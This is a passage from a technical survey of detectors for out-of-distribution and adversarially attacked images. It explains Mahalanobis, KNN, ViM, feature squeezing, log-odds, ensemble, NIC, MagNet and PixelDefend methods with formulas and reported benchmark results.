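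Lee and colleagues justified the formula by a link to the softmax. If the features of every class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. They inferred that the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian, which doesn't follow, because other distributions can also lead to softmax probabilities. Their experiments gave better evidence, since assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the softmax.

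The full detector also changes the image slightly and combines the distances from several layers. It works in three steps:

1. At the end of each block of layers, it averages every channel over the image to get a feature vector $h_\ell(x)$ and finds the nearest class mean in that layer.
2. It moves each pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance to that mean, much as ODIN does for the softmax score, and measures the distance again.
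3. It adds up the distances from all the layers, weighted by a logistic regression.

It must store the class means and a covariance matrix for each layer, together with the layer weights and the step size.

Lee and colleagues trained two networks, a DenseNet with 100 layers and a ResNet with 34, on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of house numbers. As abnormal images they used the other datasets, small versions of ImageNet photographs (TinyImageNet) and photographs of scenes (LSUN). For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the abnormal images, they measured how much each step added:

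| Detector | House numbers caught when 95% of normal images pass | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| with the change to the image | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| with all layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| with both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The distance alone was better than the softmax score but caught far fewer OOD images than ODIN. The detector outperformed ODIN only with the added steps, which need tuning. Lee and colleagues trained the layer weights on examples that included images from the same OOD dataset they used to test the detector.

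They also tried tuning without OOD images, using normal images altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) as the abnormal examples. Performance held up for only some pairs of datasets, though they describe it as maintained. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the share of scenes caught barely changed, from 98.9% to 98.1%, but the share of house numbers caught fell from 96.4% to 75.8%. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the share caught fell from 91.9% to 41.9% for house numbers and from 90.9% to 56.6% for scenes. ODIN did worse under the same conditions, catching 12.2% of the house numbers and 31.6% of the scenes.

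For the tests on attacks, Lee and colleagues compared their detector with LID. They used 10% of the test images to train the logistic regressions, once on the attack that the detector would face and once on FGSM only. One of the attacks, DeepFool, looks for the closest image that gets a different answer. These are the AUROC values for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | LID, trained on the same attack | Mahalanobis, trained on the same attack | LID, trained on FGSM | Mahalanobis, trained on FGSM |
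|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| BIM | 96.3% | 99.6% | 95.4% | 98.9% |
| DeepFool | 88.5% | 91.6% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 82.2% | 95.8% | 77.5% | 93.9% |

Ma and colleagues reported an AUROC of 99% for LID against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 82% here. The networks and attack settings differed, so a detector's score against one attack on one network is a poor predictor of its score in other settings. None of the attacks in the table was designed to evade the detector.

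The claim that one method handles both problems needs qualifying, because the formula is the same but the best results came from separate sets of layer weights, trained on OOD images for one task and on attacks for the other. The version trained only on FGSM attacks comes closest to a single detector. It detected most attacks well but was unreliable on OOD images.

Using all the layers also worked less well on larger images. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested the Mahalanobis distance on a large network trained on ImageNet-1K. The average AUROC over four OOD datasets was 87% with the final features alone, but dropped to 56%, barely above chance, with lower layers included. Most later work uses only the features just before the logits, according to *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025).

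### Correlations between features

Operators who don't know what abnormal images to expect can't train layer weights on them. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, avoided the problem by using only the ranges of values that occur on the training images. Their detector looks at pairs of channels. Let $F_\ell$ be a matrix with a row for each channel of layer $\ell$ and a column for each position in the image. The Gram matrix of order $p$ is

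$$G_\ell^{p} = \left(F_\ell^{p}\,{F_\ell^{p}}^{\top}\right)^{1/p},$$

with the powers and roots taken element by element. An entry is large if two channels respond strongly at the same positions. Suppose one channel responds to orange and another to stripes. A tiger activates both in the same places, so their entry is large. An orange lying next to a zebra activates both channels in different places, and the entry stays near zero. Higher orders give more weight to the strongest responses.

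*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) describes the remaining steps. The detector reads all hidden layers and stores the smallest and largest value of every entry for each class. For a new image, it looks up the ranges for the predicted class, measures how far each entry falls outside its range, normalises these deviations by layer, and adds them up. The threshold is the total that 95% of normal images stay below.

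Storing every entry takes a lot of memory when there are many classes. A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries, so with 1,000 classes the minima and maxima for a single order come to about 263 million numbers. One odd training image can also widen the ranges. Sastry and Oore reported that their method generally matched or beat the best detectors on far-OOD images, including detectors that had access to OOD examples.

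### Nearest neighbours

Counting neighbours requires no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, used the labels of the neighbours in every layer. For each possible class $j$, their method counts the neighbours that disagree:

$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_\ell \big|\{\, i \in \Omega_\ell(x) : y_i \ne j \,\}\big|,$$

where $\Omega_\ell(x)$ contains the $k$ nearest training images in layer $\ell$. It then compares this count with the counts on a separate set of normal images. An adversarial dog may have dogs as neighbours in the early layers and cats in the late ones, so no class fits it well. The method has to store the training images' features in every layer, their labels, and the counts for the separate set.

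Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, reduced the idea to one layer and one distance. Their detector, KNN, scales the features before the last layer to length one and measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image:

$$a_{\text{KNN}}(x) = \|z - z_{(k)}\|_2, \qquad z = \frac{h(x)}{\|h(x)\|_2}$$

After the scaling, the distance between two feature vectors depends only on the angle between them. Without the scaling, the FPR95 on ImageNet was 61 points higher. Normal images tended to have longer unscaled feature vectors than OOD images, so two normal images could be far apart even if their vectors pointed in similar directions.

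KNN stores the features of the training images. For a ResNet-50 and the roughly 1.3 million training images of ImageNet-1K, these take more than 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number, while the class means and covariance matrix for the Mahalanobis distance take about 25 megabytes. KNN can also work with a small sample of the training images. With a random 1% of them, and $k$ reduced from 1,000 to 10, the FPR95 was 54.3%, compared with 54.7% for the full set.

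Sun and colleagues also ran a standard statistical test of whether the features of each class were Gaussian, and it rejected that hypothesis. In their experiments, KNN had a lower average FPR95 than the Mahalanobis distance, 29% against 38% on CIFAR-10, but which method did better depended on the images. The Mahalanobis distance let through only 9% of the house numbers, compared with 28% for KNN, but 84% of the photographs of places, compared with 48% for KNN.

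On ImageNet, the gap was much larger, with an FPR95 of 55% for KNN and 87% for the Mahalanobis distance. That comparison probably makes the Mahalanobis distance look worse than it is. Its AUROC was only 55%, close to what Wang and colleagues measured when they included lower layers. Müller and Hein compared the two methods on 44 ImageNet networks, using only the features before the last layer, and found the opposite order, with an average FPR95 of 42.5% for the Mahalanobis distance and 48.9% for KNN.

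KNN also improved with supervised contrastive training, which pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. This training lowered KNN's FPR95 on ImageNet from 55% to 38%, and clipping the features as in ReAct lowered it further to 26%. These figures are averages over four test sets: one of species, two of scenes, and one of textures. In a harder test, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the abnormal, the FPR95 was still 39% with contrastive training.

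### Combining the features with the logits

A distance in feature space can detect differences that don't appear in the logits. A ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features but only 1,000 logits on ImageNet, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without altering any logit. The logits, however, better indicate how strongly an image resembles particular classes. Wang and colleagues' 2022 detector, ViM, uses both features and logits.

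ViM first finds the directions in which the features of the training images vary most, the principal subspace. The part of an image's feature vector outside this subspace is the residual. In the two-dimensional example, the principal direction is the first axis, so $(2,0)$ has a residual of length 0 and $(0,2)$ has one of length 2. ViM then treats the length of the residual as the logit of an extra class meaning "none of these" and takes the softmax probability of that class as the score:

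$$a_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha r(x)}}{e^{\alpha r(x)} + \sum_i e^{z_i}}, \qquad r(x) = \|R^\top (h(x) - o)\|_2$$

The columns of $R$ are the directions outside the principal subspace, and the offset $o$ is a point computed from the last layer's weights and biases. The constant $\alpha$ scales the residual so that the extra logit and the largest ordinary logit have the same average over the training images. ViM takes only the final features and the logits as input, and it stores $R$, $o$ and $\alpha$.

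For an image with logits $(5,1,0)$ and an extra logit of 5, the score is 49%. Doubling the length of the residual would raise the extra logit to 10 and the score to 99%. The score ranks images in the same order as $\alpha r(x) - s_{\text{energy}}(x)$, so ViM is in effect the energy score with a penalty for unfamiliar features.

Wang and colleagues tested ViM's two components, the energy score and the residual, separately on their ImageNet network. On textures, the AUROC was 81% for the energy score, 98% for the residual and 99% for ViM. On photographs of species, it was 84% for the energy score, 77% for the residual and 89% for ViM. Two other scores, one of them ReAct, beat ViM on the species. The species images had the smallest average residual of the four test sets, so their features outside the principal subspace gave little evidence that the images were abnormal. ViM had the highest average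 AUROC over the four sets, 91%, followed by the Mahalanobis distance at 87%.

### Near-OOD images and the corrected Mahalanobis distances

Near-OOD images are difficult for distance-based detectors because most of their features are normal. A wolf has the fur, ears and posture of a dog, and training a network only to tell dog breeds apart doesn't require it to learn features that separate wolves from dogs. Even if it learns a few, the distance is summed over all directions, so differences in those few can be too small a part of the total to notice.

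The Mahalanobis distance can miss a large difference in one direction because it also includes the normal variation in all the others. If the features are Gaussian with $d$ dimensions, the squared distance of a normal image to its own class mean averages $d$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. For $d = 1024$, the mean is 1,024 and the standard deviation is about 45. Suppose wolf images differ from dog images by five standard deviations in one direction and vary like them in all the others. This adds 25 to their average squared distance, just over half a standard deviation, so the AUROC would be only about 65%. A detector that measured only that direction could separate the two groups almost perfectly.

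Relative Mahalanobis, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021 for near-OOD images, fits a second Gaussian to all training images together, ignoring their classes, and subtracts the distance to it:

$$a_{\text{rel}}(x) = a_{\text{M}}(x) - (h(x)-\mu_{\text{all}})^\top \Sigma_{\text{all}}^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_{\text{all}})$$

Variation that has nothing to do with the classes appears in both terms and largely cancels. Suppose dogs have a mean of $(3,0)$ and cats of $(-3,0)$, each with variances of 4 and 0.25 as before. The two groups together have a mean of $(0,0)$ and variances of 13 and 0.25. The ordinary Mahalanobis score is 4 for a slightly unusual dog at $(3,1)$ and 2.25 for a fox at $(0,0)$, halfway between the classes, so the dog looks more abnormal than the fox. The relative scores are $-0.69$ for the dog and 2.25 for the fox, so the fox correctly looks more abnormal.

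The subtraction can also remove useful evidence. An image at $(3,4)$ is eight standard deviations from the dogs in the second direction, but its relative score is $-0.69$, the same as for the unusual dog. In real networks, the cancellation is less complete. On one ImageNet network, relative Mahalanobis lowered the FPR95 from 30.3% to 28.1% on NINCO, a dataset of new classes screened by its builders to exclude ImageNet objects, but raised it from 30.4% to 33.2% on textures.

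Müller and Hein found that the Mahalanobis distance also fails because feature vectors vary in length. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, nearly all vectors of a class have about the same length. In many ImageNet networks, the lengths varied widely within and between classes, so a single covariance matrix fitted them badly. Images with short feature vectors got small distances whether or not they were in-distribution. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the feature vectors of OOD images and got worse when they shortened them. This also explains why the Mahalanobis distance often misses black or other single-colour images, which produce weak responses in the network.

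Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, scales every feature vector to length one before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. KNN already did this, but they know of no earlier work that applied it to the Mahalanobis distance without also normalising during training. Averaged over 44 networks and five OOD datasets, the FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 41.9% for ViM. In a test of one network on 17 sets of artificial images such as noise, the ordinary distance let through at least 10% of the images in 14 sets, and the normalised distance did so in none. Three networks did slightly worse with the normalisation, including two vision transformers whose training had already given them feature vectors of fairly even length.

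SwinV2-B, a transformer for which the ordinary distance works poorly, shows how the corrections compare. NINCO and SSB-hard, a set of new classes chosen for their similarity to the ImageNet ones, are near-OOD. The figures are FPR95:

| Score | NINCO | SSB-hard | Textures | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 38.3% | 47.8% | 50.9% | 13.9% |
| KNN | 57.2% | 82.3% | 35.4% | 6.8% |
| ViM | 50.4% | 75.7% | 35.4% | 1.7% |
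| Mahalanobis | 58.2% | 81.4% | 41.5% | 3.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 48.2% | 74.0% | 39.7% | 3.5% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 31.3% | 62.0% | 28.7% | 1.6% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 34.4% | 62.5% | 36.8% | 3.9% |

Once the vectors had the same length, subtracting the second distance no longer helped on this network. Over all 44 networks, the relative version of Mahalanobis++ averaged an FPR95 of 38.9%, four points higher than Mahalanobis++.

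Mahalanobis++ was the best of these scores on three of the four sets, but on SSB-hard, a near-OOD set, it missed 62% of the abnormal images. The energy score, which needs no stored training data, missed 48%. With a stronger network, Mahalanobis++ missed 46.9% on SSB-hard and the energy score missed 47.8%.

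## Comparing predictions after changing the image or the network

A classifier's prediction on an ordinary photograph usually depends on many cues, such as a dog's ears, fur and outline, and a slight blur leaves most of them in place. An attack is tuned to one image and one network, and may stop working if either changes a little. Several detectors therefore change the image or the network slightly, run the classifier again, and flag the image if the prediction moves too far. This can also work for OOD images. The network wasn't trained on images like them, so a slightly different network may well give a different prediction. Most of these detectors need no stored training features, but they require extra forward passes.

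### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argued that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that the surplus gives attackers room to work in. Their detector removes some of that detail and compares the predictions:

1. It runs the original image through the network and records the softmax probabilities $p(x)$.
2. It makes simplified copies $q_j(x)$. One copy has a reduced colour depth. Another has gone through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. For colour photographs there is a third, in which each small patch becomes an average of similar patches elsewhere in the image.
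3. It runs each copy through the same network and adds up the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities.
4. It flags the image if the largest of these sums exceeds a threshold.

The abnormality score is therefore

$$a(x) = \max_j \|p(x) - p(q_j(x))\|_1,$$

which lies between 0 and 2. To reduce the colour depth to $i$ bits, the detector multiplies each pixel value by $2^i - 1$, rounds it, and divides again. With three bits, a value of 0.52 becomes $4/7 \approx 0.57$. If an attacker has raised the pixel to 0.55, it also becomes 0.57, and the attacker's change is gone.

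Suppose the classes are dog, cat and car, and an attacked photograph of a dog gets probabilities of (0.05, 0.93, 0.02). With fewer colours it gets (0.60, 0.37, 0.03), a difference of 1.12, and after the median filter it gets (0.85, 0.12, 0.03), a difference of 1.62. The score is the larger difference, 1.62. An unaltered photograph might get (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) originally, (0.93, 0.06, 0.01) with fewer colours and (0.80, 0.17, 0.03) after the median filter, which gives a score of 0.30. Xu and colleagues' threshold for CIFAR-10 was 1.14, so the detector would flag only the attacked photograph.

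They chose each threshold so that at most 5% of a set of normal images exceeded it, which requires no examples of attacks. They then tested up to eleven attacks per dataset, all designed without knowledge of the detector:

| Dataset | Forward passes | Successful attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

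These averages depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Six of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 were versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the detector caught 98% to 100% of each. It caught only 21% of the FGSM images and 55% of the BIM images. Each of these rates comes from only about 50 images. Xu and colleagues suspected that the detector misses these two older attacks because they make larger changes, which mild squeezing doesn't undo. Raising the CIFAR-10 threshold to cut false alarms to 1.28% lowered the share of successful attacks caught to 62%.

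The detector needs several squeezers because each suits a different kind of attack. Reducing the colour depth erases small changes to many pixels, but not large changes to a few. On MNIST, the detector used black-and-white copies to catch every Carlini-Wagner attack that limited the largest change to any pixel, but only 56% of those that limited the number of altered pixels. A median filter removes isolated extreme pixels, and with a 3-by-3-pixel window it caught 89% to 100% of the second group.

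### The log-odds test under noise

Adding random noise to an attacked image often weakens the wrong class without dislodging it, so comparing the final answers would miss the effect. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, measured the movement of the logits instead. Let $y$ be the class that the network predicts and $c$ any other class. Under noise $\eta$, class $c$ gains on the predicted class by

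$$g_c(x,\eta) = \big[z_c(x+\eta) - z_y(x+\eta)\big] - \big[z_c(x) - z_y(x)\big].$$

Noise makes the network slightly less certain about normal images too, and by different amounts for different classes. The detector therefore compares the gain with its mean $\mu_{yc}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{yc}$ on training images of class $y$, and averages over many noisy copies:

$$\bar g_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\!\left[\frac{g_c(x,\eta) - \mu_{yc}}{\sigma_{yc}}\right]$$

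It flags the image if $\bar g_c(x)$ reaches the threshold $\tau_{yc}$ for any class $c$.

Suppose an attacked image of a dog has logits of 9 for cat and 6 for dog, and noisy copies of the image average 7.5 and 6.5. The network still predicts "cat", but dog has gained 2 relative to cat. If the average gain for real cat images is 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised gain is $(2-0.3)/0.5 = 3.4$, which would be very unusual for a real cat. The class with the excessive gain is also a good guess at the original answer. A second classifier trained on these gains recovered the correct class for 92.7% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with 2.6% for the undefended network.

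Roth and colleagues found that attacked images were farther from the nearest class boundary than the originals were, at an average distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. Closeness to a boundary therefore doesn't explain why attacked images are unstable. The attacked images lay in narrow cones surrounded by the original class, so steps in random directions tended to lead back towards it.

They tested the detector against projected gradient descent (PGD). On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 brightness steps out of 255, it caught 99.1% of the attacks on a large network with 0.2% false alarms, and 93.8% on a small one with 1.4%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2 steps, it caught at least 99.6% on each of five networks, with false alarms between 0.3% and 1.9%. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, it caught 91.6% with 4.8% false alarms. They had calibrated the detector on attacks with an $L_\infty$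 budget, the kind used in the PGD tests, which may explain some of the difference.

Using logits probably helps against attacks that produce very confident answers. With two classes, if the wrong class's logit lead over the right one falls from 15 to 8, its probability falls by only about 0.0003. Feature squeezing, which compares probabilities, would detect almost no change, although the log-odds have changed by 7. The test needs one forward pass for the original image and one for each noisy copy. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that other researchers later got past the test with attacks designed against it.

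### Other changes to the image

Erase-and-restore deletes random pixels and fills the gaps from their surroundings (inpainting). *Exploiting the Sensitivity of $L_2$ Adversarial Examples to Erase-and-Restore* (2020) describes a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that the network had classified correctly. Erasing 5% to 15% of the pixels cut accuracy to between 24% and 36%, and inpainting them brought accuracy back to between 90.5% and 96.6%. Erasing and inpainting also cut the success rate of Carlini-Wagner attacks from 100% to between 3.1% and 7.1%. On ImageNet, with 5% of the pixels erased and inpainted, the network still classified 96.3% of the normal images correctly, and about 4% of the attacks succeeded.

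A detector that flagged every image whose class changed would have caught at least 93% of the CIFAR-10 attacks, with false alarms on 3% to 10% of the normal images. The false alarm rate would be higher in use because the test left out images that the network had already misclassified, which are often the least stable. One round requires two forward passes and the inpainting.

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain*, Tian and colleagues (2021) trained a second classifier on images put through a wavelet transform, which separates coarse structure from fine detail. The two classifiers learn the same classes but different boundaries between them. They usually agree on a normal image, but an attack tuned to the original classifier has a less predictable effect on the second. A small detector network, trained on normal and attacked images,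 compares their outputs. The method requires training the second classifier and running each image once through both.

CADet, which members of the BROAD team introduced in 2022, compares features instead of class probabilities. It uses a network trained by contrastive learning, which teaches the network, without class labels, to give similar features to randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the same image. For a new image, CADet makes a set of such copies and computes their average similarity to each other and their average similarity to copies of held-out normal images. It flags the image as abnormal if a weighted sum of the two averages is low. The first average tests the stability of the features, while the second is closer to the distance-based methods. CADet needs one forward pass per copy, and the features of the held-out images can be computed in advance.

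### Dropout and ensembles

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at every step. Normally, all units are active once training is over. Monte Carlo dropout keeps the random switching on and runs the same image $T$ times, so that each run uses a slightly different network. Feinman and colleagues used the spread of the resulting softmax vectors $p^{(t)}$ as an abnormality score:

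$$a(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|p^{(t)}\|^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p^{(t)}\Big\|^2$$

If two runs give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), the score is $0.70 - 0.52 = 0.18$, and if they agree exactly it is zero. The method requires $T$ forward passes, but the layers before the first dropout layer only need to run once. As Roth and colleagues point out, Feinman and colleagues published curves for this score rather than separate detection and false alarm rates, so it is difficult to compare directly with feature squeezing.

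A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) averaged the members' softmax vectors and used the result to measure confidence. An ensemble of $M$ members needs $M$ forward passes and $M$ training runs, while dropout needs only one training run.

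Averaging alone mixes up two reasons for uncertainty. Suppose every member gives an image probabilities of 50% dog and 50% cat. For another image, half of the members are certain of dog and the other half of cat. The average is the same, but the members disagree only about the second image. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the classes, and the difference

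$$I = H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p^{(m)}\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\big(p^{(m)}\big)$$

isolates the disagreement. This quantity, the mutual information, is 0 for the first image and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for the second. In principle, it should ignore an image that is merely ambiguous and flag one that the networks have never learned to classify.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) tested both measures with Bayesian networks, which learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Each score used 500 networks drawn from the learned distribution. With 5,000 MNIST training images, the entropy of the averaged prediction had an average AUROC of 95.6% over four OOD datasets, compared with 79.4% for the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction. Mutual information reached 95.3%.

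On CIFAR-10, with networks pretrained on ImageNet, the advantage nearly vanished. The averaged prediction reached 91.2% using 500 forward passes, compared with 90.5% for the single network. The mutual information fell to 68.7%. One possible reason is that the sampled networks stayed so close to their shared pretrained weights that they rarely disagreed. If so, any method whose variants are too alike would have the same weakness.

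*Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025) compares networks that are deliberately different. The "teacher" is a trained ResNet-18, and several "student" networks with another architecture learn to reproduce its features on clean images. The detector flags an image if the students' features fail to match the teacher's. Checking an image takes one pass through the teacher and one through each student. The detector outperformed three others, including LID and the Mahalanobis detector, on two of four datasets. On the other two, it performed comparably only for large changes to the image.

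### Comparing layers within one network

Neural-network invariant checking (NIC), which Ma, Liu and colleagues introduced in *NIC* (2019), compares predictions from different layers of a single network. To get a prediction from an inner layer, it cuts the network off after that layer and attaches a new softmax layer trained on the same classes. For a normal image, the predictions change from layer to layer in a familiar pattern. An attack can break this pattern, just as it can give an image neighbours from different classes in the early and late layers.

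NIC trains a small model for each pair of neighbouring layers to recognise the combinations of predictions that normal images usually produce. Another model for each layer checks whether the feature values are in their usual range, and the detector combines all the results. The added models reuse the main network's features, so the main network needs only one forward pass, but every layer needs its own added models. Ma, Liu and colleagues tested it on eleven kinds of attack and reported accuracy above 90%.

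A later comparison produced lower figures for both NIC and feature squeezing. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nowhere to Hide*, listed the share of attacks that each detector caught, on a dataset that the comparison doesn't name. Where there are two figures, the second is for a stronger setting of the attack:

| Attack | Feature squeezing | NIC |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 29.3%, 35.3% | 43.6%, 58.5% |
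| BIM | 8.7%, 0.3% | 99.95%, 100% |
| PGD | 8.2%, 0.2% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepFool | 39.2% | 84.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 68.3%, 44.3% | 75.2%, 71.4% |
| False alarms | 5.1% | 10.1% |

NIC's higher false alarm rate gives it some advantage, but hardly enough to explain a gap of more than 90 points on PGD. A confident attack can produce a prediction that stays the same when the image is changed, while still causing unusual activations across the network's layers.

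### Stable attacks and unstable normal images

Feature squeezing flagged 5.1% of the normal images in that comparison but only 0.2% of the images from the stronger PGD attack, so by this measure the attacked images were more stable than the normal ones. An attack that continues after the prediction has changed can push the image so far into the wrong class that a small change no longer restores the original prediction.

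*Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection* (2022), a study by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, found the same pattern on ImageNet. Reducing the colour depth to four bits caught 100% of the Carlini-Wagner attacks, 41% of the FGSM attacks and 9% of the BIM attacks, and wrongly flagged 33% of the normal images. The average difference between the predictions before and after the reduction was 2.6 for the Carlini-Wagner images, 0.062 for normal images and 0.014 for the BIM images. (The measure here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical predictions.)

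Stronger changes to the image catch more of the stable attacks but also flag more normal images by mistake. Slanting the image slightly caught 26% of the BIM attacks with a false alarm rate of 15%. A slant five times as strong caught 71%, but the false alarm rate rose to 28%.

Some normal images are unstable because they are hard to classify. A little blur may change the predicted class of a cat half hidden behind a chair. Xu and colleagues had to set their CIFAR-10 threshold at 1.14 to keep false alarms near 5%, so squeezing moved more than half of the probability to other classes for about one normal image in twenty. The classifier probably gets many of these images wrong, so the alarms may still help detect errors, but they don't indicate an attack.

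Predictions on OOD images can be stable too. Hein and colleagues' theorem implies that, far enough from the training data, one class of a ReLU network almost always has a very large lead over the others. An image change of fixed size can alter the logits only by a limited amount, so it can't overturn that lead, and feature squeezing would produce no difference in the prediction. An ensemble may still flag such an image, because its members can each predict a different class with high confidence.

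## Generative models and reconstruction

Most of the detectors described so far use a classifier's outputs or features. A generative model learns what the training images look like, without class labels. A detector can use the model to reconstruct an image and measure the error, or compute the image's probability under the model. Both approaches require a second network, but in their basic form the score doesn't depend on the classifier, so an attack can't evade detection just by making the classifier confident in a wrong answer.

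### Reconstruction with an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input. Its encoder turns the image into a code, usually much smaller than the image, and its decoder rebuilds the image from the code. A small code can't hold every detail, so the network learns to keep what the training images have in common. An unfamiliar image should therefore come back with a larger error. If $r(x)$ is the reconstruction, the abnormality score is

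$$a_{\text{rec}}(x) = \|x - r(x)\|_p.$$

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, used this error to detect attacks. They trained the autoencoders on normal images only, and on MNIST they set each threshold so that at most 0.1% of normal images exceeded it. Small attacks may leave little reconstruction error, so for CIFAR-10 they also compared the classifier's softmax output $p$ on the image with its output $q$ on the reconstruction:

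$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q)$$

MagNet compares the classifier's output on an image with its output on an autoencoder's reconstruction of that image, much as feature squeezing does with a blurred copy. Very confident outputs would barely differ, so MagNet first divides the logits by a temperature of 10 or 40. If no detector flags the image, the classifier receives the reconstruction instead of the original.

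Meng and Chen counted MagNet as successful on an attacked image if it either flagged the image or classified it correctly. By that measure, MagNet succeeded on more than 99% of the images for nine of ten attacks on MNIST, and on 76% to 100% for the ten attacks on CIFAR-10. These figures aren't detection rates, and some of the attacks were weak. The mildest on MNIST left the undefended classifier 96.8% accurate. MagNet also lowered accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images from 90.6% to 86.8%.

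MagNet's detection and reconstruction complement each other. A Carlini-Wagner attack that aims for a more confident wrong answer has to change the image more, which makes it easier to detect, while reconstruction often removes the smaller changes made by a less confident attack. All these attacks were designed without knowledge of MagNet. It failed against attackers who knew its parameters, and *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) notes that it was weaker even against some who didn't.

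The variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces the single code with a probability distribution over codes, $q(z \mid x)$. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the image:

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The expectation is high when the decoder reproduces the image accurately. The Kullback-Leibler term (KL) is a penalty for codes that are unusual under a fixed distribution $p(z)$, normally a Gaussian. To detect a shift, an operator can flag images with a low value of the expectation or of the whole bound, and one monitor for streams of images also builds on a VAE. The settings matter a great deal. Škvára and colleagues found in 2018 that VAEs beat a nearest-neighbour detector only when known outliers were available for choosing the settings, according to Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018),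 in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*

### Likelihood and PixelDefend

Some generative models compute the likelihood exactly. PixelCNN goes through an image row by row, predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, and multiplies the probabilities:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images. The model assigned systematically lower likelihoods to attacked images, even though the attacks changed no pixel value by more than 8 on a 0–255 scale. Small drops in probability compound across the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. If each value becomes 1% less probable, the image becomes about 26 trillion times less probable.

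To turn the likelihood into a test, Song and colleagues ranked a new image $x'$ among the $N$ training images:

$$\text{p-value} = \frac{1}{N+1}\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[p(x_i) \le p(x')\big]\Big)$$

If 249 of 50,000 training images are no more probable than the new image, the p-value is 0.5%. The test detected FGSM and BIM attacks better than DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks, which make smaller changes. It also detected random noise, although the classifier was still 87% accurate on the noisy images, so a low p-value is evidence of unusual pixels but not necessarily of an attack.

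PixelDefend then tries to undo the change. It goes through the pixel values in order and replaces each with the most probable value within 16 brightness steps, and the classifier labels the result. When attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps, this raised a ResNet's accuracy under the strongest attack from 0% to 46%. Accuracy reached 70% with a network also trained on attacked images. Each CIFAR-10 image took about 0.28 seconds on a 2017 graphics card. These attacks were not designed to counter PixelDefend. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) later reported one that was, which cut accuracy to 9%.

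### House numbers more probable than photographs

Song and colleagues noticed that changes that raised an image's likelihood under PixelCNN were much harder to detect than changes that lowered it. This turned out to be a serious weakness for OOD images. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured the likelihood it assigned to house numbers from SVHN. Glow is a flow, a model that converts an image into Gaussian noise by reversible steps and so can compute the image's exact probability density.

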